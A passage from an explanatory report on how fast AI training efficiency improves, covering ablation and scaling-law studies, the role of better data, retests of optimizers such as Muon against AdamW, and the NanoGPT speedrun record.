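Anson Ho led both the Rosetta Stone paper and the 2012–2023 statistical estimate. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho drew on much of this evidence to give a best guess of a 10-fold efficiency gain per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

Ho's figure of 10 times a year is a guess, not the result of a formula, and Ho says it could change from day to day. Ho starts from estimates for pretraining, which cluster at several times a year, and from cases such as GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, then raises the total to account for post-training. The first reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10 times on tests such as GPQA Diamond, and other estimates put individual post-training techniques at 5 to 30 times. But these are mostly one-time gains, not yearly rates. The only yearly figure Ho lists for post-training, 3 times, is an informal estimate that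 Anthropic gave without any reasoning.

Ho also gives a reason to doubt that efficiency improves 10 times a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's software would be nearly a million times as efficient. Matching DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-2's methods would then take around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, thousands of times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Ho finds it hard to see how the visible changes in design could account for such a large gain, and suspects that better data, including text written by stronger models, explains much of it.

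An interval of 2 to 50 per year means that the compute needed to match an earlier model halves every 12 months at the slowest and about every 2 months at the fastest. Over three years, the gain compounds to a factor of 8 at the lower limit and 125,000 at the upper. For forecasting the frontier, the Rosetta Stone paper's figure of 6 is easier to interpret than Ho's 10, because it is based on the most capable models and excludes those known to be distilled, but its range of 1 to 50 makes it no more precise.

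## Testing efficiency gains by retraining old and new recipes

Estimates based on existing models cannot cleanly separate the effect of better methods from the effects of better text or more compute, because developers change all three at once. Experimenters can change one at a time, for example by training one model with an old recipe and another with a new recipe on the same text. Researchers outside the large companies can afford to do this only with small models, so the main uncertainty is whether the gain would be the same size in large models.

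### Removing and adding improvements

Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They tuned the learning rate for each version and measured the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Component | Newer choice | Older choice | Efficiency gain |
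|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | Before each layer | After each layer | 1.87 |
| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of the tokens | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function, a non-linear step in each layer | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine | Linear or inverse square root | Under 1.05 |

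No single change doubled efficiency. At the same loss, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. This combined gain was much smaller than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separately measured gains.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a University of Chicago team instead added improvements to an older design. They trained small versions of GPT-2 in two sizes for 50,000 steps each.

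| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Product of the three single gains | 3.65 | 1.92 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A gain below 1 means the changed model needed more compute than the original. Multi-query attention and sparse attention save memory or computation on long texts, so they help little when models are small and texts are short. The team classifies both as compute-dependent because their results improve with model size, although neither gave a real gain at 110 million parameters.

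The team classes the first three changes as compute-independent, meaning they help at every scale. Yet their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped far short of a full run's roughly 600,000 steps. But the result is a reason not to assume that a gain of 3.5 in a very small model would hold in a large one.

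### Why single gains do not multiply

Suppose two changes double efficiency when used together but do nothing separately. Removing either one from the new design halves its efficiency, so an experimenter who removes them one at a time credits each with improving efficiency by a factor of 2. Multiplying these factors gives 4, but the true combined factor is 2. Adding the changes one at a time to the old design would give each a factor of 1, and their product, 1, would be too low.

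Two changes that solve the same problem cause the opposite errors. Removing one from the new recipe does little harm while the other is still there, so multiplying the effects measured by removal underestimates the combined gain. Adding either one to the old recipe gives the full benefit, so multiplying the effects measured by addition overestimates it.

In the results from Gundlach and colleagues, the changes seem to depend on each other. They compare testing an old component in a modern model to putting the engine of an early twentieth-century Model T into a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than in the car it was built for, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. When they reverted four components at once to build a "retro" transformer, efficiency fell only 1.33-fold, while the gains measured one at a time multiply to 3.55. That gap accounts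 for nearly all of the difference between 7.9 and 21.7.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, much closer to 3.55. The corresponding gain over the LSTM is 5.9 instead of 7.9. In the Chicago experiments, which added changes to an older design, the combined gain was within about 6% of the product of the single gains. Multiplying single gains can therefore be roughly right, but only a training run with all the changes together can confirm it.

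### How a gain can grow with compute

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer uses attention. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, to find out how the gap in efficiency changes with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times as efficient at 2.5.

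This growth follows from the shape of the two scaling laws. Suppose the reducible loss of the old method is A₁ × C^(−a₁) and that of the new method is A₂ × C^(−a₂). The two reach the same loss with compute C₁ and C₂ when

A₁ × C₁^(−a₁) = A₂ × C₂^(−a₂)

Solving for C₁ and dividing by C₂ gives the efficiency gain:

C₁ / C₂ = (A₁ / A₂)^(1/a₁) × C₂^(a₂/a₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C₂ is raised to the power of zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows as a power of compute for as long as both laws hold.

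For the LSTM, the fitted values are A₁ = 39.7 and a₁ = 0.067. For the retro transformer, they are A₂ = 74.9 and a₂ = 0.089. The formula becomes

gain = 0.000077 × C₂^0.328

so the gain roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | LSTM compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 3.46 | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.5 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.30 | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 29 |
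| 10²⁰ | 1.24 | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 0.81 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 |

Nobody invents anything between the first row and the last, yet a fit like Ho and colleagues' could count this growth as software progress.

The modern and retro transformers have nearly equal exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as constant. If this small difference is real, it would double the gain between 10¹⁵ and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is still minor compared with the 200-fold growth in the table.

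### Rebuilding the gain from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues' halving time implies a 22,000-fold gain, and Gundlach and colleagues used their own curves to estimate how much of it they could explain. For the 2023 compute budget, they used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a figure taken from the trend for notable models.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to retro transformer, with parameters and text split by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
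| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two changes, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the total. The reconstruction is a factor of 6.5 below 22,000 and a factor of 28 below the 93,000 that Ho and colleagues' halving time gives for these eleven years.

The totals have also changed since the paper's first version, released in November 2025. That version explained a gain of 6,930, which left a gap of only about 3. It also extended the estimate to 2025. According to a summary by MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for 91% of the gains in that extended estimate. The current version has a lower total but the same main conclusion.

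Some of the missing factor may come from changes that Gundlach and colleagues left out because the evidence was too uncertain. They cite estimated factors of 1.68 for better ways of splitting text into tokens and up to 3 for better data, which together would give a factor of up to about 5.

Their estimate of a twofold gain from mixture of experts may also be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies, one that puts the gain at 7 for 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20 for 10²⁰ FLOP. Both found that it grows with compute. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total to about 11,800 and cut the gap to a factor of 1.9. But the two studies disagree so much that the choice of figure could hide almost any remaining error.

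If the reconstruction is roughly right, developers with small compute budgets have gained much less from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Forethought uses figures from the first version of the paper to compare a budget that grew from 2017 to 2025 with one that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The gain was 21,400-fold for the growing budget (a halving time of about 7 months) and 155-fold for the fixed one (about 13 months). The 155-fold gain comes mostly from the switch to transformers.

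### How far the curves can be trusted

The largest transformer in these experiments was trained with about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends the transformer's curve by about five orders of magnitude. The LSTM's curve has to extend roughly eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM trained, because an LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a 2023 transformer. Nobody will train an LSTM with that much compute to check the estimate, and LSTMs might stop improving long before that point.

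Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors in the exponents. If the LSTM exponent were 0.0667 rather than the rounded 0.067, the gain in the last row of the table would be 1,800 instead of 1,400. Gundlach and colleagues tested larger errors by changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed at its measured value, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they kept the coefficients fixed instead. The first range is fairer because the second allows curves that no longer fit the measurements. The older estimate of 22,000 still falls within the first range, so the experiments neither confirm nor contradict it.

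Tuning may affect the results as much as curve fitting does. Gundlach and colleagues found that dropout, an older technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training, did more harm than good in LSTMs. Removing it lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Their fitted curve implies that an LSTM would otherwise need about eight times the compute for that improvement, which is as large as the whole gap they measured between LSTMs and transformers at small scale. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings may exist, and they could change the LSTM's exponent as well as its starting level.

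Other choices may have favoured the LSTM. The models processed only 128 tokens at a time, and much of a transformer's advantage comes from using long texts. The transformer's exponent agrees with a study that used the same tokenizer and found values between 0.092 and 0.106. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154, but with different text and a different tokenizer.

The original 2017 transformer paper provides a check at intermediate scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* uses its translation results to estimate a 20- to 50-fold efficiency gain over the best earlier models, at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' curves give about 77-fold for 2017 budgets. The estimate from translation should be somewhat lower, because the earlier translation models were better than a plain LSTM. The comparison supports the first one or two orders of magnitude of the extrapolation but not the rest.

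The 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla rule was calculated rather than measured by experiment, and the calculation uses the faulty constants from the original Chinchilla paper. With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the gain is about 2.4-fold. This correction raises the transformer's share of the total gain but leaves the total unchanged, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the LSTM against a transformer with a good split between model size and data, then divided that gain between the transformer and the Chinchilla rule.

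In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho finds that the paper gives considerable support to scale-dependence but is not decisive, because it extrapolates so far. That seems right. The experiments show clearly that the transformer's advantage grows with compute in small models. The figure of 3,360 is much weaker evidence, useful mainly for showing that a few changes could explain most of the measured progress.

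### The case that most progress comes from data

Gundlach and colleagues trained and tested all their models on the same web text, so their results exclude any benefit from better text. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better text helps much more than most changes to models do. Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's earlier Llama 2 but performs far better. Beren attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training text, which is larger and contains much more material resembling the tasks used to test models.

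Beren compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. A pupil prepared for an exam since birth will beat an equally able one who has never seen a similar exam. Spending on data is consistent with the argument, as Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. But this spending shows only that developers value data. Qwen3 also used much more compute than Llama 2.

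A reader of the essay objected that Gundlach and colleagues, in the first version of their paper, had explained all but a factor of 3 of the 22,000-fold gain without invoking better data. A coauthor of the paper replied that they do not claim data fills the remaining gap, and that they measure loss, not performance on tests. Better text can greatly improve test scores without lowering loss on a fixed collection of web pages.

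### Crossing old and new text with old and new models

To settle the question, Beren proposed training an old and a new model recipe on both old and new text with the same compute. In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment of this kind. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using combinations of the two, with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from Ai2, and the collections ranged from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, a carefully filtered set of web pages.

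The researchers compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice, because the training texts differed and losses were therefore not comparable. They gave every model the same tokenizer and context length, and for each combination they looked for the best split between parameters and tokens.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and the newer model recipe by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain. This supports Beren's view for small models, but the result depends on the tests. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, patents and program code, did worse than the older and much smaller OpenWebText. The tests used multiple-choice questions in everyday English, which have little to do with The Pile's material, and The Pile might have done better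 than OpenWebText on a programming test.

The two gains multiply to 44. But the researchers also compared the 2019 model on 2019 text with the 2025 model on 2025 text, and found a joint gain of 1.57 times a year. Over six years, that compounds to 15, with an error range of 11 to 20. The joint gain is about a third of the product, a shortfall similar to the one Gundlach and colleagues found for their single changes.

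This seems to conflict with their finding that improvements in text and models are mostly independent. To test for independence, they trained all 49 combinations of text and model at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and predicted each score by adding one effect for the text and one for the model. The sum explained 88% of the variation in scores.

Both results can be right, because the first concerns compute and the second concerns test scores. If scores rise by 4 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a 44-fold gain is worth only 1.9 points more than a 15-fold gain, despite being three times as large. Such a small difference for the newest combination could easily go undetected, because the sum leaves 12% of the variation unexplained and the researchers trained each of the 49 combinations only once.

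The conversion from points to compute can also differ between text collections. If scores rise faster with compute on the newer text, the points that a better model adds there correspond to less compute. Effects that add up in points would then not multiply as efficiency gains. The joint figure of 15 is the appropriate measure of overall progress from 2019 to 2025 because it comes from comparing the two complete recipes.

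A rate of 1.57 times a year is about half of Ho and colleagues' estimate and far below estimates based on later models that match earlier ones. The experiment leaves out much of what those estimates include. It starts after the switch to transformers, holds the tokenizer fixed, and excludes post-training and newly written or synthetic text. The researchers also tuned little besides the learning rate, so they consider their figures for models less certain than the error ranges suggest.

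### Whether gains from data last at larger scale

Careful selection of text helps small models most, so the factor of 12 might shrink in larger ones. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests this with more than 500 models and up to about 10²² FLOP, a thousand times the largest budget in the crossed experiment. The team ranked web pages by their similarity to practice questions from standard tests and trained on the highest-ranked ones. This gave an efficiency gain of 4.7 over the unfiltered pool.

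The gain therefore did not vanish at larger scale, but the best filter became looser. At 10²⁰ FLOP, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best. At 10²³ FLOP, which is beyond the runs used for the fit, the predicted best share was 30%. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports the same pattern for models trained on images with captions. The strictest filters did best with little compute but worst with 20 times as much, because by then the models had seen the same few examples too often.

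The gain also varied widely between tests, from 1.8 on WinoGrande to 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. On 39 other tests that the team had not used to choose the text, the same models averaged 44.2, compared with 46.3 for models trained on an ordinary filtered collection. Part of the apparent improvement in data quality is therefore a closer match to the chosen tests, as Beren's comparison with exam preparation suggests.

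Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether filtering helps at all when compute is plentiful. They trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, but only after many passes over the text.

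For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the unfiltered text could start to beat training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about a thousand times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, a gap that would take a little over four years to close if compute grew fivefold a year. Filtering should therefore still help today's largest runs, though probably less than it helps small experiments. The prediction is based on samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and it is about loss on other text collections, which may not reflect an advantage on particular tests.

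None of these experiments covers synthetic text or text bought from experts, which may matter more for current models than filtering. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho concludes that better data and scale-dependent algorithms both matter, and that neither fully accounts for the measured gains. He adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than algorithms whose gains depend on increasing compute.

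### What model research does besides saving compute

The researchers who ran the crossed experiment argue that work on models still mattered, mainly because it made large training runs possible. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become impractically slow, and much research consists of solving these problems.

An efficiency gain measured on small models does not capture such work. FlashAttention, for example, rearranges the attention calculation so that chips spend less time moving data. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, it cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes. Its efficiency gain was still exactly 1, because the number of operations needed to reach a given loss did not change. Gundlach and colleagues also note that some of the changes they tested save little compute but make training more reliable. They found it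 nearly impossible to scale up transformers trained with the older optimizer, SGD, when each batch held more than 128 examples.

If an old recipe fails above a certain size, no amount of compute lets it match a new one, and the efficiency gain has no finite value. The factor of 3.7 for models therefore covers only improvements at a scale where the 2019 recipe still works. It fairly measures how much compute newer recipes save in a small run, but it is a poor guide to how far the 2019 recipe could have scaled.

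In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a summary of the Chicago team's work, Josephson (2025) guesses that compute-dependent changes account for about 99% of the historical gain. Josephson argues that laboratories with more compute are better placed to find these changes, because they can look useless or harmful in small tests. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed although few groups can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs 10¹⁹ operations, the largest compute budget in the crossed experiment, in about seven hours.

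## Checking a claim that a method or model learns faster

Papers and company announcements often report that a new method learns "twice as fast" as an old one. This can mean that it reaches the same result with half the training steps, tokens, operations, clock time or money. In each step, the training program processes a batch of text and then adjusts the parameters once. A method can be twice as fast by one of these measures and slower by another.

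### Steps, tokens, operations, time and money

Suppose a developer trains a model of 1 billion parameters in 100,000 steps, with 500,000 tokens in each batch. A data-selection method is claimed to reach the same loss in half the steps. For each step, the program runs the forward pass on five times as much text as the model will be trained on, then runs the backward pass only on the fifth with the highest loss. The forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the backward pass takes 4. The figures in the table are for eight H100 chips at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

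| | Ordinary training | With selection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100,000 | 50,000 | Half |
| Tokens learned from | 50 billion | 25 billion | Half |
| Tokens read | 50 billion | 125 billion | 2.5 times |
| Operations (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 17% more |
| Clock time | 26 hours | 31 hours | 17% more |
| Cost | $420 | $490 | 17% more |

The developer could truthfully announce that the new method is twice as fast, although it takes longer and costs more. If the developer ran the new method on sixteen chips and the old one on eight, the new run would take only 15 hours, but it would still cost $490.

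In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary training with two methods that select text during training, selective backprop and RHO loss, giving each the same training time. After six hours, the two methods averaged 75.3 and 75.7 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while ordinary training averaged 77.1. After 24 hours, the three were about level. Ordinary training did as well as the other two even when they didn't count the time spent selecting text.

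The measure that matters depends on what the developer is short of. A developer with too little good text should count tokens. One with plenty of chips may care most about steps, because steps have to run one after another, while many chips can share the work within each step. Operations are easy to compare across machines but leave out the time chips spend moving data. Clock time includes it but varies between machines, so Kaddour and colleagues timed 1,000 steps of each method on one reference machine and multiplied the average time per step by the total number of steps.

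The cost of training a model depends on chip prices as well as methods. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026, Karpathy reported training a model with a higher test score for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost fell 600-fold, or by a factor of 2.5 each year, but better methods account for only part of that fall.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach splits the saving for an earlier copy of GPT-2, which cost Karpathy $672 in 2024, into three factors: chips had become about 10 times cheaper for the same speed, the copy needed about 3 times fewer operations, and the remaining factor of about 2.25 came from better use of the chips. However, the factor of 10 assumes that the H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second, which is its peak for 16-bit numbers with sparsity. With the ordinary peak of 989 trillion, chips became only 5.5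 times cheaper, and the remaining factor rises to 4 or more.

### Why a small difference in loss becomes a large multiplier

Researchers usually measure the difference in loss between two methods and convert it into a multiplier. If reducible loss falls as C^(−a), the older method needs this many times more compute to catch up:

k = (old reducible loss / new reducible loss)^(1/a)

Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent a of 0.093 for transformers, so the power 1/a is 10.8. With this exponent, doubling compute lowers reducible loss by only 6.2%, and any other change that lowers it by 6.2% looks like a doubling of compute. The table shows the multiplier for this exponent and for the larger exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues found on different text.

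| Fall in reducible loss | Multiplier if a = 0.093 | Multiplier if a = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| 2% | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| 6.2% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The differences are even smaller as a share of total loss. Gundlach and colleagues put the irreducible loss at 1.9. For a model with a total loss of 3.00, the reducible part is 1.10, and 6.2% of that is 0.07. A paper could therefore claim "twice as fast" from a loss of 2.93 against 3.00. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the exponent for total loss can be as low as 0.05, in which case a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 40% change in compute.

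Ordinary choices of training settings can produce differences of this size. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 130 million parameters with a reasonable recipe and reached a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warm-up, the period in which the adjustments grow to full size, and halving the batch lowered the loss to 3.263. Based on the exponent and irreducible loss from Gundlach and colleagues, that drop is equivalent to about 30% more compute. The conversion is rough because the text and tokenizer were different, but a researcher who tunes only the new method can produce a gain like this by accident.

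The learning-rate schedule, which helped skew Kaplan's rule for splitting a budget, is another common cause of false gains. Suppose two methods each run for 100,000 steps and reach the same final loss, but the new one takes less time per step. When the new method finishes, the old one still has a high learning rate and a higher loss, so comparing them at that point exaggerates the gain. Kaddour and colleagues found such comparisons in several of the papers they checked. A fair test gives both methods the same training time and sets each schedule to end when that time runs out.

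### Retesting optimizers said to be twice as fast

Optimizers, the rules for adjusting parameters, are a good test case because researchers have published many claims about them and since retested several. The standard optimizer, AdamW, keeps running averages of the recent slopes of the loss and of their squares for each parameter, and uses the two to set the size of the adjustment. Muon instead treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and evens out the adjustment so that a few strong directions of change do not dominate. Sophia uses estimates of the curvature of the loss.

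Wen and colleagues list ten published claims that an optimizer trains models faster than AdamW. Eight of the claimed speedups, including those for Muon and Sophia, are twofold. *Muon* (2025) likewise reports that Muon needs 48–52% of AdamW's operations to reach a given loss, with slightly larger savings in larger models.

Kaddour and colleagues retested Sophia and another optimizer, Lion, on two older language models, BERT and T5. They tuned each method's settings and trained for 6, 12 or 24 hours. After 24 hours, the BERT models averaged 77.9 on GLUE with AdamW, 72.3 with Sophia and 71.4 with Lion. This contradicts the claim that the newer optimizers are reliably faster, but the test may understate how well they can perform. Lion's six-hour scores had a standard deviation of 13.7 points over three runs, which suggests unstable training that other settings might have fixed.

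Wen and colleagues tuned more thoroughly. They compared eleven optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They ran this full search on the smaller models, then fitted a formula to predict the best settings at 1.2 billion parameters. In a check with AdamW, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search.

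Each gain is the estimated number of tokens AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss, divided by the number the other optimizer used. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The gains from Muon and a related optimizer, SOAP, fell from about 1.3 times in the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. The largest models trained with Muon did no better than those trained with AdamW on ten tests, averaging 66.98 against 67.15.

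Weak baselines explain much of the gap between the claims and the retest. Several of the original papers trained AdamW with a learning rate taken from GPT-3's recipe. Wen and colleagues doubled AdamW's speed on a 100-million-parameter model by changing only the learning rate. Sophia's developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their program did not fully shuffle the training text, which made a low rate look best. With properly shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage in models under half a billion parameters.

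A gain of 1.1 is close to the limit of what such a test can detect. By the formula above, it lowers reducible loss by 0.9%, or about 0.009 when the reducible loss is 1. That is only three times the 0.003 difference that Wen and colleagues treated as too small to matter when tuning.

Poor tuning can also hide a real gain. Qiu and colleagues suspected that Muon's advantage had shrunk because its settings suited small models better than large ones. They searched for good settings at 190 million parameters and used theory to calculate how those settings should change as the model grows. Muon, SOAP and a third optimizer, Shampoo, then stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the learning rate and weight decay (a slight shrinking of the parameters at every step) constant, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule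 that works for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW for the largest model.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the researchers behind the first large retest, supports this explanation. It again found a gain of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. When the researchers held constant the overall size of each weight matrix and of each adjustment to it, a method they call Hyperball, the gain rose to 20–30%. In a single comparison at 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. If the reducible loss was about 1, that would be a gain of roughly 1.5 times. But the researchers chose the settings of both runs by hand, and a poor choice for AdamW could have produced the same difference.

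In the largest retest, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at the ordinary batch size of 25 million tokens, and its advantage was clearest with larger batches. Training on 3 trillion tokens takes about 120,000 steps with 25-million-token batches and about 40,000 with batches three times as large, ignoring a gradual increase in batch size at the start. A model trained with Muon and the larger batches scored 74.0 on MMLU, compared with 73.4 for AdamW at the ordinary batch size. Muon thus allowed training in about a third as many steps on the same number of tokens, which helps a developer who has enough chips to process the larger batches.

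The test scores were mixed, however. The 72-billion-parameter model did better on programming with Muon, averaging 63.5 against 59.0, but worse on mathematics, with 80.8 against 84.0. Khona and colleagues also did not tune each optimizer separately. They adapted AdamW's learning rates so that the typical adjustment was the same size for all methods. Qiu and colleagues argue that this rule becomes wrong as models get wider, so the comparison may favour one optimizer.

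| Retest | Parameters | How the researchers chose settings | Muon's gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 0.13–1.2 billion | Search, then extrapolation | Up to 1.4, falling to about 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19–1.4 billion | Search at the smallest size, then scaling rules | About 1.4 throughout |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026 | 1.2 billion | Search, then extrapolation | About 1.1, or 1.2–1.3 with Hyperball |
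| Khona and colleagues | 30 and 72 billion | Matching the size of adjustments | Lower loss, but no multiplier |

Batch size can even change the ranking of optimizers. In another 2025 retest, Semenov and colleagues found that two variants of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the retest's small batches, which held 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, compared with at least 400,000 in their own experiments. The variants average out random noise, which is a bigger problem in small batches.

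These gains are measured in tokens or in the operations of the forward and backward passes, so they leave out the time taken by Muon's extra arithmetic. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning, training a small image model took 1.0 to 1.2 times as long with Muon as with Adam for the same work. If Adam needs 1.1 times as many tokens as Muon, but Muon takes 1.2 times as long per token, the Muon run takes 9% longer. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that good software keeps the extra time below 10%, in which case the two runs would take about the same time.

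Large developers have nevertheless adopted Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. This is good evidence that Muon is useful at full scale, but it does not confirm a twofold gain. Muon also stores one running average instead of AdamW's two, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists more stable training among Muon's advantages. The controlled tests support a gain of 1.1 to 1.4 times over a well-tuned AdamW in small models, with an additional benefit for developers who use very large batches.

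### What a speedrun record proves

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes in January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds that autumn. Because the hardware is identical and anyone can rerun the published code, this 19-fold reduction is much better evidence than most claims of faster training, though only for this one task.

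Most of the gain came from using fewer operations. Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the operations behind each record and found that better use of the chips accounted for only a factor of about 1.1. The total saving was about 30-fold by 2026, which Gundlach converts to 1.6 times a year by counting from GPT-2's release in 2019. Counting only the two years of the contest would give about 5.5 times a year. The longer period is reasonable if the contest's starting recipe was no better than OpenAI's in 2019, but participants made progress much faster than researchers normally do on a single small model.

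A fixed model and a fixed loss keep the contest fair, but they also limit what we can conclude from a record about other models. Participants can choose settings that suit only this size, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. Gundlach finds similar but slightly smaller gains at 1.5 billion parameters, so many of the improvements carry over. Records at a single size also cannot show whether a method's advantage grows with compute.

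Another track of the contest counts only training steps. The model, text and design stay fixed, and participants may change only the optimizer and related settings. AdamW took 5,625 steps and Muon took 3,325, which suggests Muon learns about 1.7 times as fast. But Muon's settings were tuned, while the AdamW figure came from a single run. AdamW with Hyperball needed 4,875 steps, which reduces Muon's advantage to about 1.5 times. Since this track has no time limit, an optimizer could win even if each step took much longer.

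In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents carried out about 10,000 runs on this track, using 14,000 chip-hours. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% reduction. At an average of 1.4 chip-hours per run, this saves about 0.03 chip-hours each time. It would take half a million runs to save as much compute as the search used, so the search's practical value depends on whether the improvements also work in larger models.

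The agents made mistakes like those in published comparisons. They did not always retune the learning rate before testing a new optimizer, so they may have rejected good ideas too early. They gave up on SOAP in the first round, but a later record used it for part of the model. They also rarely tried removing earlier changes. When Prime Intellect had one agent do this and retune some settings, it saved another 20 steps because some of the changes were harmful.

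### Whether people learn a million times more efficiently

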